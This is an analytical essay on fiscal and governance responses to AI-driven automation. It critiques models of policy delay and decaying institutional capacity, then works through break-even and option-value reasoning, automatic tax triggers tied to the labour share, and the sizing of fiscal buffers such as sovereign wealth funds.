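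The penalty for delay can grow faster than the delay itself without any hysteresis. Suppose a tax removes 5% of the remaining excess inequality every year, and an economist measures the result in year 50. If the tax starts immediately, 8% of the excess is left. If it starts in year 20, 21% is left, and if it starts in year 40, 60% is left. The first twenty years of delay add about 14 points and the next twenty add 38. A later tax leaves more in year 50 only because it has had less time to work, so an economist who instead measured 50 years after each starting date would find 8% every time.

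Wossnig measures outcomes at the end of a run of fixed length, so a later tax has less time to work, which probably accounts for some of the penalty for delay. In the current version, wealth inequality settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit, which makes a lasting effect of delay less likely. Comparing early and late taxes after the same number of years in force would show whether delay has a lasting effect.

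The experiment also measures wealth inequality, not state capacity. Wossnig's simulated government can impose and collect the tax equally well at any date, so the result shows the effect of delay on inequality when state capacity stays intact. A state that lost tax inspectors while it waited would do worse by an unknown amount. The experiment doesn't yield a date either, because automation follows a schedule that Wossnig chose in advance.

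### A model of decaying capacity

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, does give dates. The setting is a future in which AI can do most human intellectual work and decides what information reaches governments. Because dramatic events get the most attention, governments spend their money and experts on visible crises and neglect prevention. Human deliberation comes to look slow and expensive, so officials delegate more decisions to AI, get less practice, and become less able to challenge it. Sahoo models this with two equations. The first, in slightly simpler notation, is

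C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − αU(t))

C is an institution's capacity to contest and change what AI systems recommend, which is narrower than state capacity. D is the share of decisions it delegates to AI. U is 1 in a year when the institution leaves its own capacity unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ, the erosion from delegation, at 0.08 a year and α, the loss from disuse, at 0.09. An agency that delegates half its decisions but still uses its own capacity loses 4% of that capacity in a year. One that delegates every decision and leaves its capacity unused loses 17%.

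The second equation closes the loop:

D(t) = f(S(t), 1/C(t))

S is how strongly AI systems amplify attention-grabbing events. Delegation rises when S rises or capacity falls, but Sahoo does not specify the function f, so nobody could reproduce the results from the equations alone.

Sahoo argues that once capacity drops below a threshold, rebuilding it would cost more than institutions are willing to spend when AI is already doing the work. In Sahoo's paper, institutions reach that point in 15 to 20 years without mitigation. Formal channels for challenging AI decisions and minimum funding for high-impact problems extend this to 25 to 35 years, though a chart in the same paper gives 25 years, plus or minus four. Constitutionally protected budgets for prevention extend it to about 38 years.

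Sahoo also tests other decay rates, which give 8 to 12 years at the fastest and 40 to 50 at the slowest. But Sahoo never states the threshold, which affects the date at least as much as the decay rate does. The table shows how many years an institution would take to fall to various thresholds if it delegated everything from the start and stopped using its own judgement.

| Capacity left at the threshold | Slow decay (5% a year) | Sahoo's main rates (17%) | Fast decay (30%) |
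|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 25% | 27 | 7 | 4 |
| 10% | 45 | 12 | 6 |
| 5% | 58 | 16 | 8 |

Under these conditions, a deadline of 15 to 20 years at the main rates implies an institution can still recover until it has lost around 95% of its capacity. If delegation grew gradually, the threshold would be higher. A minister who thought an agency could not recover after losing half its capacity would get a four-year deadline from the same equation.

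The equation guarantees decline because every term inside the brackets subtracts from capacity. Whatever the decay rates, an institution that keeps delegating loses capacity every year until it has almost none. Sahoo reports that a point of no return appears under every set of rates and takes this as evidence that the conclusion is robust, but it follows from the form of the equation. The equation also cannot produce the recovery that Sahoo reports for the most ambitious package of reforms. If hiring and training added 4% a year, the agency that delegates half its decisions would maintain its capacity indefinitely and face no deadline.

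*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Sahoo, like Kulveit and colleagues, wrongly starts from healthy institutions, when institutions and public reasoning were already declining before anyone delegated much to AI. Among other evidence, it cites a rise in the share of American adults at or below the lowest level of literacy, from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. A worse start makes little difference in Sahoo's equation. An institution that began with 70% of full capacity and lost 17% a year would reach any threshold only about two years sooner than one that began at full capacity. The objection matters more for policy than for timing, because limiting delegation to AI would not stop a decline that had other causes.

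### The evidence for the decay rates

Sahoo bases the 8% and 9% rates on published studies, but several of them are not about how people and organisations lose skills.

Sahoo cites a monthly loss of 10% to 15% in people's ability to correct an AI system they rely on, which would be the most relevant figure if it were sound. The citation gives the title of one paper but lists some co-authors of another. The title is from *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which tested how well people learn to recognize when an AI system is likely to be wrong. Some of the listed co-authors worked instead on *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which found that explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its advice whether or not it was correct. That finding is bad news for human oversight, but it is an effect of explanations, not a loss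 of skill over months.

Sahoo claims that complex skills fade by 10% to 20% a month without practice, citing *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* (Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown, 2009). That paper is about short-term memory, and it argues against the idea that such memory fades merely because time passes. On the knowledge that organisations lose through outsourcing, Sahoo cites *Organizational Learning* (Argote and Miron-Spektor, 2011), which sets out a theoretical framework for how organisations turn experience into knowledge. Sahoo also cites a paper on superintelligence and corporate capitalism for a figure on what organisations lose when staff change roles, and a 1989 book for a figure on the privatisation of British prisons. The first privately run prison in Britain opened three years after that book was published.

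The conversion from monthly to annual rates is also wrong. An institution that lost 10% to 15% of its capacity each month would lose between 72% and 86% of it in a year, but Sahoo uses the monthly figures to support an annual rate of 10% to 15%.

Sahoo's historical test uses the US federal budget. Spending that Sahoo classifies as prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and did not recover when the economy did. Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of total federal spending, which cannot be right, since the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. The percentages only make sense as shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. Even if the dollar figures are accurate, the decline is just under 3% a year, close to Sahoo's slowest rate for erosion from delegation. Most of the decline happened before governments could delegate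 much to AI, and a smaller budget might reflect a change of priorities rather than a loss of ability.

Sahoo's rates of skill loss are guesses, and so are the dates calculated from them. Officials who stop making difficult decisions probably do get worse at them, but the records of institutions that have declined are better evidence of how quickly this happens.

### Political delay

Governments also lose time between noticing harm and acting on it. The EU took about four years to pass its General Data Protection Regulation after the Commission proposed it. Suppose voters need 18 months to recognise that lost jobs are part of a trend, and legislators need another two and a half years to respond. If a government has only ten years left in which it can act, the harm has to become visible within the first six.

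Lobbying could weaken the law after it passes. A law that would achieve 60% of its aim under full enforcement achieves 15% if companies win exemptions and delays that remove three-quarters of its effect. A modeller who combined these lags with rapid growth in AI companies' political influence could easily put the closing date as early as 2027.

Such a date would depend almost entirely on how quickly lobbying turns into influence, which is very hard to measure. Lobbying on that scale might also provoke voters and rival industries to organise against it. Competition between the United States and China, or freely available models, could stop any small group of companies from becoming so powerful. Legislatures can also move fast in an emergency, as the British Parliament did when it passed the Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020. A slow crisis might never create that urgency, so it is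 sensible to plan for the usual delays, though they could be shorter.

### Why none of these dates is a deadline

All these arguments depend on damage that compounds. In Humayoon's account, each feedback loop weakens the remedies for the others. Wossnig's wealthy households earn returns on their returns, and Sahoo's officials delegate more as they become less able to judge. Each mechanism is plausible, and together they are a reason to take delay seriously. But they do not confirm one another's timing, because it depends on quantities that the modellers chose or left open. Wossnig chose the pace of automation, Sahoo chose the decay rates and an unstated threshold, and Humayoon left the length of each stage open.

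A usable deadline would have to be specific to one agency and one policy. Suppose a tax office has 1,000 auditors, would need 600 of them to run a new tax on AI profits, and has a net loss of 4% of its auditors a year after recruitment. It would fall below 600 in about 12.5 years. If passing the law and building the systems took five years, the government would have to decide on the tax within about seven years. With a net loss of 2% a year, it would have about 20 years to decide, and if recruitment kept pace with departures, there would be no deadline. A finance ministry can find most of these numbers in its staff records. The minimum of 600 is probably the hardest to estimate, since AI might let fewer auditors do the same work.

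## Choosing between acting now, waiting and setting automatic triggers

A finance minister may know that the tax office could run a new tax on AI profits for only another 12 years, but must still decide when to introduce it. The government could legislate now, wait for better evidence, or pass a law that introduces the tax automatically if labour's share of national income falls far enough. The best choice depends mostly on how likely serious damage is and how much worse a late response would be, but also on what the government would learn by waiting.

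### A break-even calculation

Suppose a government can protect its capacity now for €1 billion. In the good case, AI does little harm and the government has wasted its money. In the bad case, a government that waited has to carry out a late reform costing €4 billion. If p is the probability of the bad case, waiting costs €4p billion on average, so acting now is cheaper when p is above 25%.

Late reform may also fail, because by then the government may lack the staff to carry it out. Suppose it fails one time in four, and a failure costs 20 in total, including the money spent on the attempt. The average cost of being late is then

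¾ × 4 + ¼ × 20 = 8

and the break-even probability falls to one in eight, or 12.5%. A minister who puts the bad case at 15% should therefore wait if late reform is sure to work, but act now if it has a one-in-four chance of failing. With a failure rate of 10%, the threshold would be about 18%, and with 50% it would be about 8%. The published models of delay offer almost no guidance on this number.

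The calculation assumes that early action always works, that it has no benefits in the good case, that the government recognises the bad case as soon as it arrives, and that a cost in ten years counts as much as a cost today. Relaxing the first assumption makes waiting more attractive. If early action fails one time in four and the government then has to pay the average late cost of 8 as well, the expected cost of acting early rises from 1 to 1 + 2p, and the threshold rises from 12.5% to about 17%. Relaxing the second assumption makes early action more attractive. If half of the early spending would have been worthwhile anyway, for example because better auditors collect more of the existing taxes, the threshold falls to about 6%.

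### What waiting is worth

So far, waiting in the example has only delayed the expense. Waiting also lets a government find out which case it is in, and economists have a way of valuing that. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Wild land can't be restored once it is built on, so an owner who waits keeps the choice of whether to build. That choice has a value of its own, called option value, which an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

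Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the problem to two periods. At the start of the second, the owner learns what the land is worth. If W is the second-period value of the wild land and D the value of the developed land,

option value = E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D])

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is what the owner can expect by deciding after the news, and the second is what the owner can expect by deciding before it. Suppose the developed land will be worth 6, and the wild land either 10 or 0 with equal probability. An owner who has to decide now compares 6 with an average of 5, and builds. An owner who can wait keeps the land wild if it turns out to be worth 10 and builds otherwise, for an average of 8. The option value is 2, so building immediately makes sense only if it earns at least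 2 more in the first period than leaving the land alone.

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book, *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Suppose a factory costs 100 and would earn 11 this year, then either 16 or 6 a year forever, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, building it now yields an expected profit of 21. If the firm waits a year, it will build only if earnings rise to 16, for a profit of 76. The expected profit from waiting is half of that, discounted by one year, or 34.5, so the firm should wait even though building now is profitable. Fisher shows that the two models are formally equivalent, and that in both, waiting has value only because the decision maker learns something by waiting. The OECD sets the same condition for using option value in cost-benefit analysis.

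In both examples, it is better to wait for the news before taking the irreversible step. But for a government worried about its own capacity, both acting and waiting may have irreversible consequences. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes this problem in environmental policy. A government often can't recover the money it spent on a policy if the danger turns out to be small, which favours waiting. Environmental damage is also often permanent, which favours acting early in case the danger is large. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis overlooks both effects.

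In most of the climate models that Pindyck reviews, the sunk cost of policy is the larger effect, because a strict policy commits society to a large expense while a short delay adds only a little more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere. Models that include a possible catastrophe can reverse this, but only if the chance of catastrophe rises steeply with the amount of gas. The most cautious results come from a model in which catastrophe occurs when the gas reaches a critical level that nobody knows in advance.

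When an agency loses a few per cent of its experts each year, the damage builds slowly, like greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, so waiting one more year does little harm. The case for acting early is much stronger if there is some unknown level of staffing below which the agency can't recover. Pindyck objects that climate modellers largely assumed the catastrophes in their models instead of inferring them from evidence. So far, the thresholds in models of declining state capacity are also largely assumed.

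How much money a government can recover if the danger never comes depends on the measure. It can still spend any savings it set aside, but it loses everything it spent on a computer system for a tax that nobody ever has to pay. A new cash benefit is easy to cancel legally but hard to cancel politically, because the recipients will defend it. Ministers should therefore be quicker to adopt measures they can reverse, even if these cost more at first.

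### The case for waiting and the case against

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that option-value models leave out. Governments can easily control a new technology, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and firms depend on it, and controlling it is slow and expensive. AI makes Collingridge's dilemma more severe if it also erodes state capacity, because the government gets weaker as the technology becomes more entrenched. In the break-even example, each year of waiting gives a better estimate of p but may also raise the cost of late reform and the chance that it fails.

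The main advantage of waiting, according to Dynan and colleagues, is that a government can design its policy for the effects that occur. Support for unemployed office workers would do little if the problem turned out to be untaxed profits. Early rules can also be mistakes. Winter and Bullock cite the American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping until the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. They add that laws of this kind are hard to change once in place. If a government prepares for a danger that never arrives, it also spends money it could have used to reduce its debt or run its hospitals.

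Dynan and colleagues, however, point out that economists need time to collect and analyse data, and legislators need more time to agree. Their example is the "China shock", the loss of American manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but the best-known study of the damage to American workers was not published in a journal until 2013. Much of the policy discussion came after the economic and social consequences had become deeply entrenched. With AI, delay could also remove some options. If most of the gains go to wealthy owners of capital, those owners will have more political influence by the time economists can prove it.

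The China shock is a single case, and economists remember it because it went badly. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), by the political economist Andy Hall, gives an example of the opposite error. Many educated people in the 1960s were certain that overpopulation would become the defining political issue of their time, and they were wrong. A government that had spent heavily to follow their advice would have gained little.

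Dynan and colleagues suggest a compromise, which they compare to insurance. A government could start policies on a small scale that would be useful in several possible futures, and expand them if AI proves disruptive. One candidate is a modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme that supported and retrained workers who had lost their jobs to imports. Expanding a programme that already has staff, forms and a budget is easier than creating one in a crisis. Dynan and colleagues did not estimate the cost, but they think it "might not be large", partly because technology and trade will keep displacing workers however AI develops.

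### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose a more ambitious version of this idea for regulating advanced AI, which they call radical optionality. Governments would hold back on restrictive rules for now and build the ability to regulate competently later. They would require AI companies to report safety information, protect employees who reveal dangers, test new models, help companies guard against theft, and hire more experts than current laws require. The strategy is radical because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it.

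They deal with public safety and national security, not tax revenue, but a finance ministry could copy the approach. It could require large AI companies to report their sales and profits by country, train auditors to check the figures, and draft a tax without imposing it. In the break-even example, suppose this preparation costs 0.2, cuts the cost of late reform from 4 to 2, and cuts its failure rate from 25% to 5%. The average cost of being late then falls from 8 to 2.9. The table compares the expected cost of each choice.

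| Probability of the bad case | Act now | Wait | Prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.78 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 3.20 | 1.36 |

On these invented figures, preparing is the cheapest choice whenever the probability lies between about 4% and 28%. That range is wide enough that a minister could choose to prepare without a precise estimate. The advantage disappears if preparation is expensive or does little to make late reform work.

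Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would impose only negligible burdens on AI companies and that the real costs would fall on taxpayers. The claim about companies is plausible for reporting rules. They calculate that a rule the American government proposed and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. That estimate leaves out the work of preparing test results and descriptions of security measures, though the largest companies already produce much of that material. None of the companies objected to the rule in principle, but OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the nature and frequency of the reports. Winter and Bullock accept that audits would be more burdensome, and that badly drafted whistleblower protections could encourage frivolous lawsuits or help employees take trade secrets.

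The burden on government looks more serious. Private employers can pay AI specialists many times a government salary, as Winter and Bullock acknowledge, so a larger budget doesn't quickly produce a larger staff. Public debt also makes ambitious new programmes hard to fund, as Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. Ball's example is the American bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has not received the money it needs even though the controls often have bipartisan support. A member of North Carolina's AI council interviewed for *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) said that the officials who had to implement the council's plans were overwhelmed, and that the state had paced some commitments to match the staff available.

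Ball would leave much of the work to competing private regulators, which could adopt new technology faster. Winter and Bullock reply that the government would still have to license and supervise those regulators. Both approaches need skilled officials, who are scarce, and an AI office would recruit some of them from the same pool as the tax authority. Britain has shown that a determined government can build such an office. Its AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, and Bullock (2026) credits it with early successes.

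Winter and Bullock justify nearly unlimited spending by arguing that, given the stakes, even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth its cost. But a measure with a 5% chance of success has to save more than 20 times its cost when it works to be worthwhile. In the break-even example, being late costs only 8 times as much as acting early, so a measure with those odds would lose money on average. The argument may hold for AI systems that could cause mass deaths, but it doesn't hold for the budget deficits that economists have estimated so far. It also can't help a ministry choose between two measures, because it would justify both.

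Giving regulators powers in advance also carries political risks. A regulator may use its new powers too early or abuse them, and Winter and Bullock rely on elected politicians to prevent this. Politicians may also dismantle the new capacity before anyone needs it. One reader replied to Bullock's article that radical optionality would be difficult in the United States after a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, which let the president fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. An agency whose leadership changes with every president will struggle to keep expert staff for an emergency that may be ten years away.

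### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger is a legal rule that starts a measure when an indicator passes a set level. Legislators can debate the measure in advance, before opposing interests have grown stronger, and don't have to find a majority during a crisis. Dynan and colleagues suggest, for example, that support for displaced workers could begin if unemployment stayed above a set level. A trigger removes most of the delay in passing a law, but the measure still can't start until the statistics are available.

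Hall proposes "self-activating triggers", under which AI companies would commit in advance to share profits and compensate people for lost jobs, but only if measured unemployment reached a certain level. Hall separately guesses that a political backlash against AI would begin once unemployment had risen by two percentage points and the public blamed AI for it. Hall admits that the two-point figure is arbitrary. It is based on elections in which the president's party lost about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, so it is a guess about how voters would react, not about when a government would run short of money or staff.

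A two-point rise in unemployment may also be too high a threshold for a trigger, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. In Dynan and colleagues' scenario of job losses and new jobs, unemployment rises by one point and another 1% of adults leave the labour force, so the trigger would never fire. In their most severe scenario, unemployment rises by two points and labour force participation falls by four, so the trigger would fire only after two-thirds of the damage had gone uncounted in the unemployment rate. The share of adults in work would be a better indicator, because it falls whether people become unemployed or leave the labour force.

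Hall also concedes that nobody can yet measure precisely how many jobs AI has eliminated, and wants companies and governments to improve the data first. Some policies, such as unemployment support, can be triggered without knowing why jobs were lost, because a laid-off accountant needs support whether the cause was AI or a recession. But a trigger for a tax on AI profits has to distinguish jobs lost to AI from other job losses.

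The United States has used one such trigger for more than fifty years. Congress created the Extended Benefits programme in 1970 to give people who have used up their regular unemployment benefit extra weeks of payments, usually 13. Under the standard rule, payments start in a state when the insured unemployment rate (the share of insured workers claiming benefit) averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. States process claims every week, so the indicator is only slightly out of date.

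The programme has worked less well than its designers hoped. The insured rate leaves out people whose regular benefit has run out, so it can fall while long-term unemployment rises. States may add a second rule based on the ordinary unemployment rate, which must be at least 6.5% and at least 1.1 times the rate in the same months of either of the previous two years. If unemployment in a state jumps from 5% to 9% and stays there, the extra benefits start in the first year and continue through the second. They stop in the third year because the rate is no higher than in either of the previous two, even though just as many people are out of work. Many states faced this problem after the 2008 financial crisis, and in December 2010 Congress temporarily let them compare the current rate with those of the previous three years. Congress also passed separate emergency extensions in 2008 and 2020 because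 the automatic programme did too little.

The comparison with earlier years prevents false alarms in states where unemployment is always fairly high. The same comparison would work badly for AI, which might reduce employment permanently. A trigger meant to detect lasting damage needs a fixed baseline, because otherwise it will switch off once the earlier years include the damage too.

### Drafting a trigger on the labour share

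A law based on the labour share might read as follows:

> If the labour share, averaged over the latest eight quarters, is at least 3 percentage points below its average for 2015 to 2024, the corporate tax rate rises by 2 percentage points on the following 1 January. The tax authority receives a tenth of the extra revenue to hire auditors. The increase ends when the eight-quarter average has stayed within 1 percentage point of the 2015 to 2024 average for two years.

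The two-year average filters out brief fluctuations, and the separate rule for ending the increase keeps the tax rate from repeatedly rising and falling when the share is near the threshold. The trigger could still misfire in several ways.

The trigger could fire too late. Suppose the labour share starts to fall by 1 point a year. A two-year average lags about a year behind, so it would take four years to show a 3-point drop. If the statistics take another year to appear and become reliable, and the tax starts six months after that, the labour share will already have fallen by 5.5 points. The tax office from the earlier example, which loses 4% of its auditors a year, would still have about 800 of its original 1,000, above the 600 it needs. If it lost 8% a year, it would fall below 600 about seven months after the tax started.

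A trigger based on a fall in the labour share could fire for the wrong reason. The labour share often falls early in an economic recovery, when profits rebound before wages do. In an oil-exporting country, it falls when oil prices rise. Statisticians can also change the measured share by revising how they divide self-employed people's income between wages and profits. If such events produced a false alarm in 5% of years, the chance of at least one within a decade would be about 40%. Averaging over a longer period or setting a lower threshold would reduce this risk but make the trigger slower to fire.

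False alarms may be tolerable, though. In the break-even example, acting unnecessarily does 1 unit of harm and being late does 8, so a trigger is worth having even if it is wrong seven times for every time it is right. This holds only if each false alarm does so little harm. A company that moves its headquarters abroad because a false alarm triggered a tax increase may not come back when the increase ends.

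The trigger could also fail to fire when it matters most. In an economy with value added of 100, 57 might go to wages and 43 to profits. If domestic companies replace 5 of the wages with their own machines, wages fall to 52 and profits rise to 48. The labour share drops by 5 points and the trigger fires. If they instead spend those 5 on AI services from abroad, national accountants subtract the payment as an imported input, so value added falls to 95. Wages still fall to 52, but profits stay at 43, and the labour share is 54.7%, a fall of only 2.3 points. The trigger does not fire, although the government has lost just as much wage income to tax and gained no extra profits to tax. A country that buys most of its AI abroad would need a second trigger, perhaps one based on payments to foreign AI suppliers or on the total wage bill after inflation.

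A threshold written into law may also become outdated. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built the base for a leading model with a final training run that apparently cost less than $6 million. They would let a regulator update such definitions, since amending a law takes many months if it succeeds at all. But if a regulator could change the threshold for a tax trigger, a finance minister who wanted to avoid an unpopular tax increase could pressure it to do so. An independent statistical office could instead choose how to measure the labour share while the legislature kept control of the 3-point threshold.

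The legislature can always repeal the trigger, and the companies that would pay the tax have a strong incentive to lobby for repeal. Congress once tied Medicare's fees for doctors to a formula that called for automatic cuts, but it postponed the cuts more than a dozen times and abolished the formula in 2015. A trigger that raises taxes on profitable companies could easily be postponed or repealed too, especially if AI has made those companies richer by the time the increase is due. Requiring a public vote to stop the increase would at least make legislators publicly accountable for the decision. Giving part of the revenue to local governments or displaced workers would create a group with a reason to defend the tax.

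## Building fiscal buffers

In the labour share example, the tax increase began about five and a half years after the share started to fall. During those years the government would have had less revenue but just as many tax inspectors, judges and nurses to pay. A fiscal buffer, meaning savings or unused borrowing room, lets a government keep paying them until new revenue arrives. It is also the obvious answer to Humayoon's paradox that governments lose the money for remedies just as people come to need them, but how well it works depends mostly on how long the revenue loss lasts.

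### Types of buffer

| Buffer | What it protects against best | How fast a government can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low public debt | Almost any shock, including unforeseen ones | Days or weeks, through ordinary bond sales | Lenders may want more interest in a crisis |
| Rainy-day fund, held in cash and short-term bonds | A recession lasting a year or two | Days, once the law allows a withdrawal | Low returns, and usually too little money |
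| Sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests for the long term | A lasting loss of revenue | Immediately for the yearly payout, weeks or months for larger sums | Its assets may have lost value when the government needs them |
| Credit line agreed in advance | A sudden refusal by lenders to lend | Days or weeks | The government has to repay it |
| Insurance | One specified event | About two weeks for some disaster policies | Nobody sells it for AI |

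A government that cuts its debt from 100% to 85% of GDP immediately saves interest, worth 0.6% of GDP a year at an interest rate of 4%. In an emergency, it can borrow the 15% of GDP back if lenders still trust it. Paying down debt also leaves no fund for politicians to raid, but a later government can still borrow the same amount to pay for a tax cut without breaking any rule.

Savings in a separate fund are more visible, and the choice of assets determines what the savings can be used for. Cash keeps its value in a crash but earns little. Shares earn more over decades, but Norway's sovereign wealth fund lost 23% in 2008, and a government that had needed the money then would have sold at a loss.

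Credit lines are suited to temporary revenue losses. The International Monetary Fund offers them to countries whose policies it considers strong, and Colombia drew about $5.4 billion from its line in December 2020. If a country's tax base had shrunk permanently, borrowing this way would only add debt to its other problems.

Insurance would fit better in principle. A Caribbean scheme pays governments within 14 days of a hurricane because the payment depends on measurements such as wind speed rather than a damage assessment. A similar contract could pay out when labour's share of national income fell, but an insurer would face claims from every client in the same few years. The closest substitute is probably holding company shares, which should gain value if income shifts from wages to profits.

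### Evidence from past crises

The best evidence for keeping public debt low comes from Christina and David Romer's *Why Some Times Are Different* (2018), which compared 24 advanced economies after financial crises. Output fell by less than 1% in countries that had started with low debt and interest rates that the central bank could still cut, and by almost 10% in countries with neither advantage. Debt accounts for only part of that difference, and countries with low debt may also be better run in other ways.

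*Fiscal Space and the Aftermath of Financial Crises* (Romer and Romer, 2019) covers OECD countries from 1980 to 2017. Governments with low debt cut taxes and raised spending much more after a crisis, and their economies suffered much less. The Romers then read accounts written at the time to find out why governments with high debt had done so little. In some cases lenders had become unwilling to lend. At least as often, policymakers chose austerity although they could still borrow. High debt therefore restricts governments partly because politicians themselves think it imprudent to borrow more. A finance minister whose country has debt of 100% of GDP might cut the tax office's budget long before lenders forced the cut.

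Chile's government drew on savings to respond to the 2009 recession. Copper provides a large and unpredictable part of its revenue, so since 2001 it has followed a budget rule that ties spending to what revenue would be at a normal copper price and normal growth. The government saved its surpluses in the mid-2000s, and by the end of 2008 the Economic and Social Stabilisation Fund held about $20 billion. By then the copper price had fallen by more than half in six months. In 2009 the government withdrew about $9 billion, roughly 5% of GDP, to cover lost revenue and a stimulus package worth 2.8% of GDP. The economy shrank by 1% to 2% that year and grew by nearly 6% the next.

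Chile also had help from its central bank, which cut interest rates from 8.25% to 0.5%, and from the copper price, which recovered within about a year. If the price had stayed low, the fund could have paid for little more than one further year like 2009.

American states are a hard test of fiscal buffers because nearly all of them have to balance their budgets, so a recession forces them to cut spending or raise taxes. Russell Sobel and Randall Holcombe studied the recession of 1990 and 1991 and found that having a rainy-day fund did little by itself to reduce fiscal stress, but states whose laws required deposits had less of it. Gary Wagner and Erick Elder later found that funds with strict rules for deposits and withdrawals made state spending about a fifth less volatile, while funds with weak rules had no effect.

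Even well-designed funds were too small for the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The states had about $33 billion in rainy-day funds, roughly 5% of a year's spending. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, counted shortfalls of more than $500 billion over the next four budget years, about fifteen times as much. Federal aid covered part of the rest, but a national government has no comparable source of aid.

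In all of these cases, the lost revenue came back when the recession ended or copper prices recovered, but a shift of income from wages to lightly taxed profits might be permanent.

### How large a buffer would have to be

Suppose AI opens a revenue gap of 1% of GDP in the first year, and the gap widens by one point a year until it reaches 5%. That is a severe case, close to the average shortfall in the Windfall Trust's least favourable scenario. To cover the first five years, the government needs

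1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15% of GDP

If it saves a fraction s of GDP every year and its investments earn m more than the economy grows, then after n years the fund, as a share of GDP, is

F = s × ((1 + m)ⁿ − 1) / m

The formula uses the margin over growth because the gap grows with the economy. With s at 1% and m at 2%, the fund reaches 14.7% of GDP after 13 years, so the government has to start saving about 13 years before the gap appears. If it starts only five years before, the fund will hold 5.2% of GDP and run out in the third year of the gap.

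When the larger fund runs out, the gap is still 5% of GDP, so each further year without a new tax would require another 5% of GDP in savings. If the government could close the gap with a new tax after three years instead of five, it would need savings of only 6% of GDP, which take less than six years to build. In this example, having the tax ready two years sooner reduces the savings needed by 9% of GDP.

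Filling a gap permanently is far more expensive. The fund can then spend only the margin by which its returns exceed growth, or it will shrink relative to the economy. At a margin of two points, a gap of 1% of GDP needs a fund of

1% ÷ 0.02 = 50% of GDP

which takes 35 years to build at 1% a year. A permanent gap of 5% needs 250% of GDP. Norway has a fund of more than that, after three decades of oil income and with a small population, but hardly any other country could expect one.

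The margin by which investment returns exceed economic growth affects the size of a permanent fund much more than the time needed to build a temporary one. Saving 15% of GDP takes 14 years if the margin is one point and between 12 and 13 years if it is three. Covering a permanent 1% gap requires a fund of 100% of GDP with a one-point margin and 33% with a three-point margin. If AI raised growth to match returns, no fund would be large enough to cover a permanent gap. A buffer can therefore give a government several years to change what it taxes, but it can't replace the tax base.

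Saving 1% of GDP is also difficult. In the United States, it would mean setting aside about $320 billion a year, and the federal government already borrows heavily to cover its spending. A government in that position can build a fund only by raising taxes, cutting spending, taking shares from companies or borrowing more.

### Where the money comes from

Borrowing is politically the easiest way to finance a buffer, but the least useful. Dynan and colleagues describe a fund that buys shares with borrowed money as a leveraged bet on business profits, and compare it to what the Japanese government has done in recent decades. If a government borrows 10% of GDP at 4% interest and buys shares that it expects to return 7%, its expected gain is 0.3% of GDP a year. If the shares then fall by 40%, it loses 4% of GDP, more than thirteen years of expected gains, and still owes the whole debt.

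If official budget projections include the expected 7% return without adjusting for risk, they hide this risk and make the borrowing appear to reduce the deficit. Legislators may then increase spending based on an improvement that isn't real. Dynan and colleagues still include modest purchases with borrowed money in their insurance approach, because the risk is limited while the sums are small.

They also suggest starting the purchases automatically once capital's share of income passes a set level. This would probably work worse for buying shares than for raising a tax, because investors buy shares when they expect profits. By the time national statistics showed a higher capital share, the shares would already be expensive.

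The alternative is to fund it from taxes, including taxes that companies pay in shares. Dynan and colleagues cite a proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for a one-time tax that generative AI companies would pay in their own stock, and one by Mark Garman that would apply to all companies. The narrower tax would need a legal definition of an AI company, or a way to calculate how much of a company's profit comes from AI.

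*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by proposing that the public receive shares in return for its support. Companies that receive major research grants, public computing power or government contracts would hand over 1% to 5% of their equity, and an automation levy would raise more money. The levy requires estimating how much of each task's value came from people and how much from machines, which may be even harder than defining an AI company. The design is still a proposal, with a plan to test it in simulation.

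Dynan and colleagues give several reasons for a government to own shares instead of raising the tax on profits. Selling a public holding would face larger political and legal obstacles than cutting a tax rate, which a narrow majority can do. This matters if AI makes owners of capital more powerful. People may also regard income from shares as something they have earned. Finally, companies that avoid tax do so to pay their shareholders more, so a government that holds shares benefits from the avoidance. This last advantage is smaller if a company pays no dividends and the law forbids the fund to sell its shares.

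### What the fund should own

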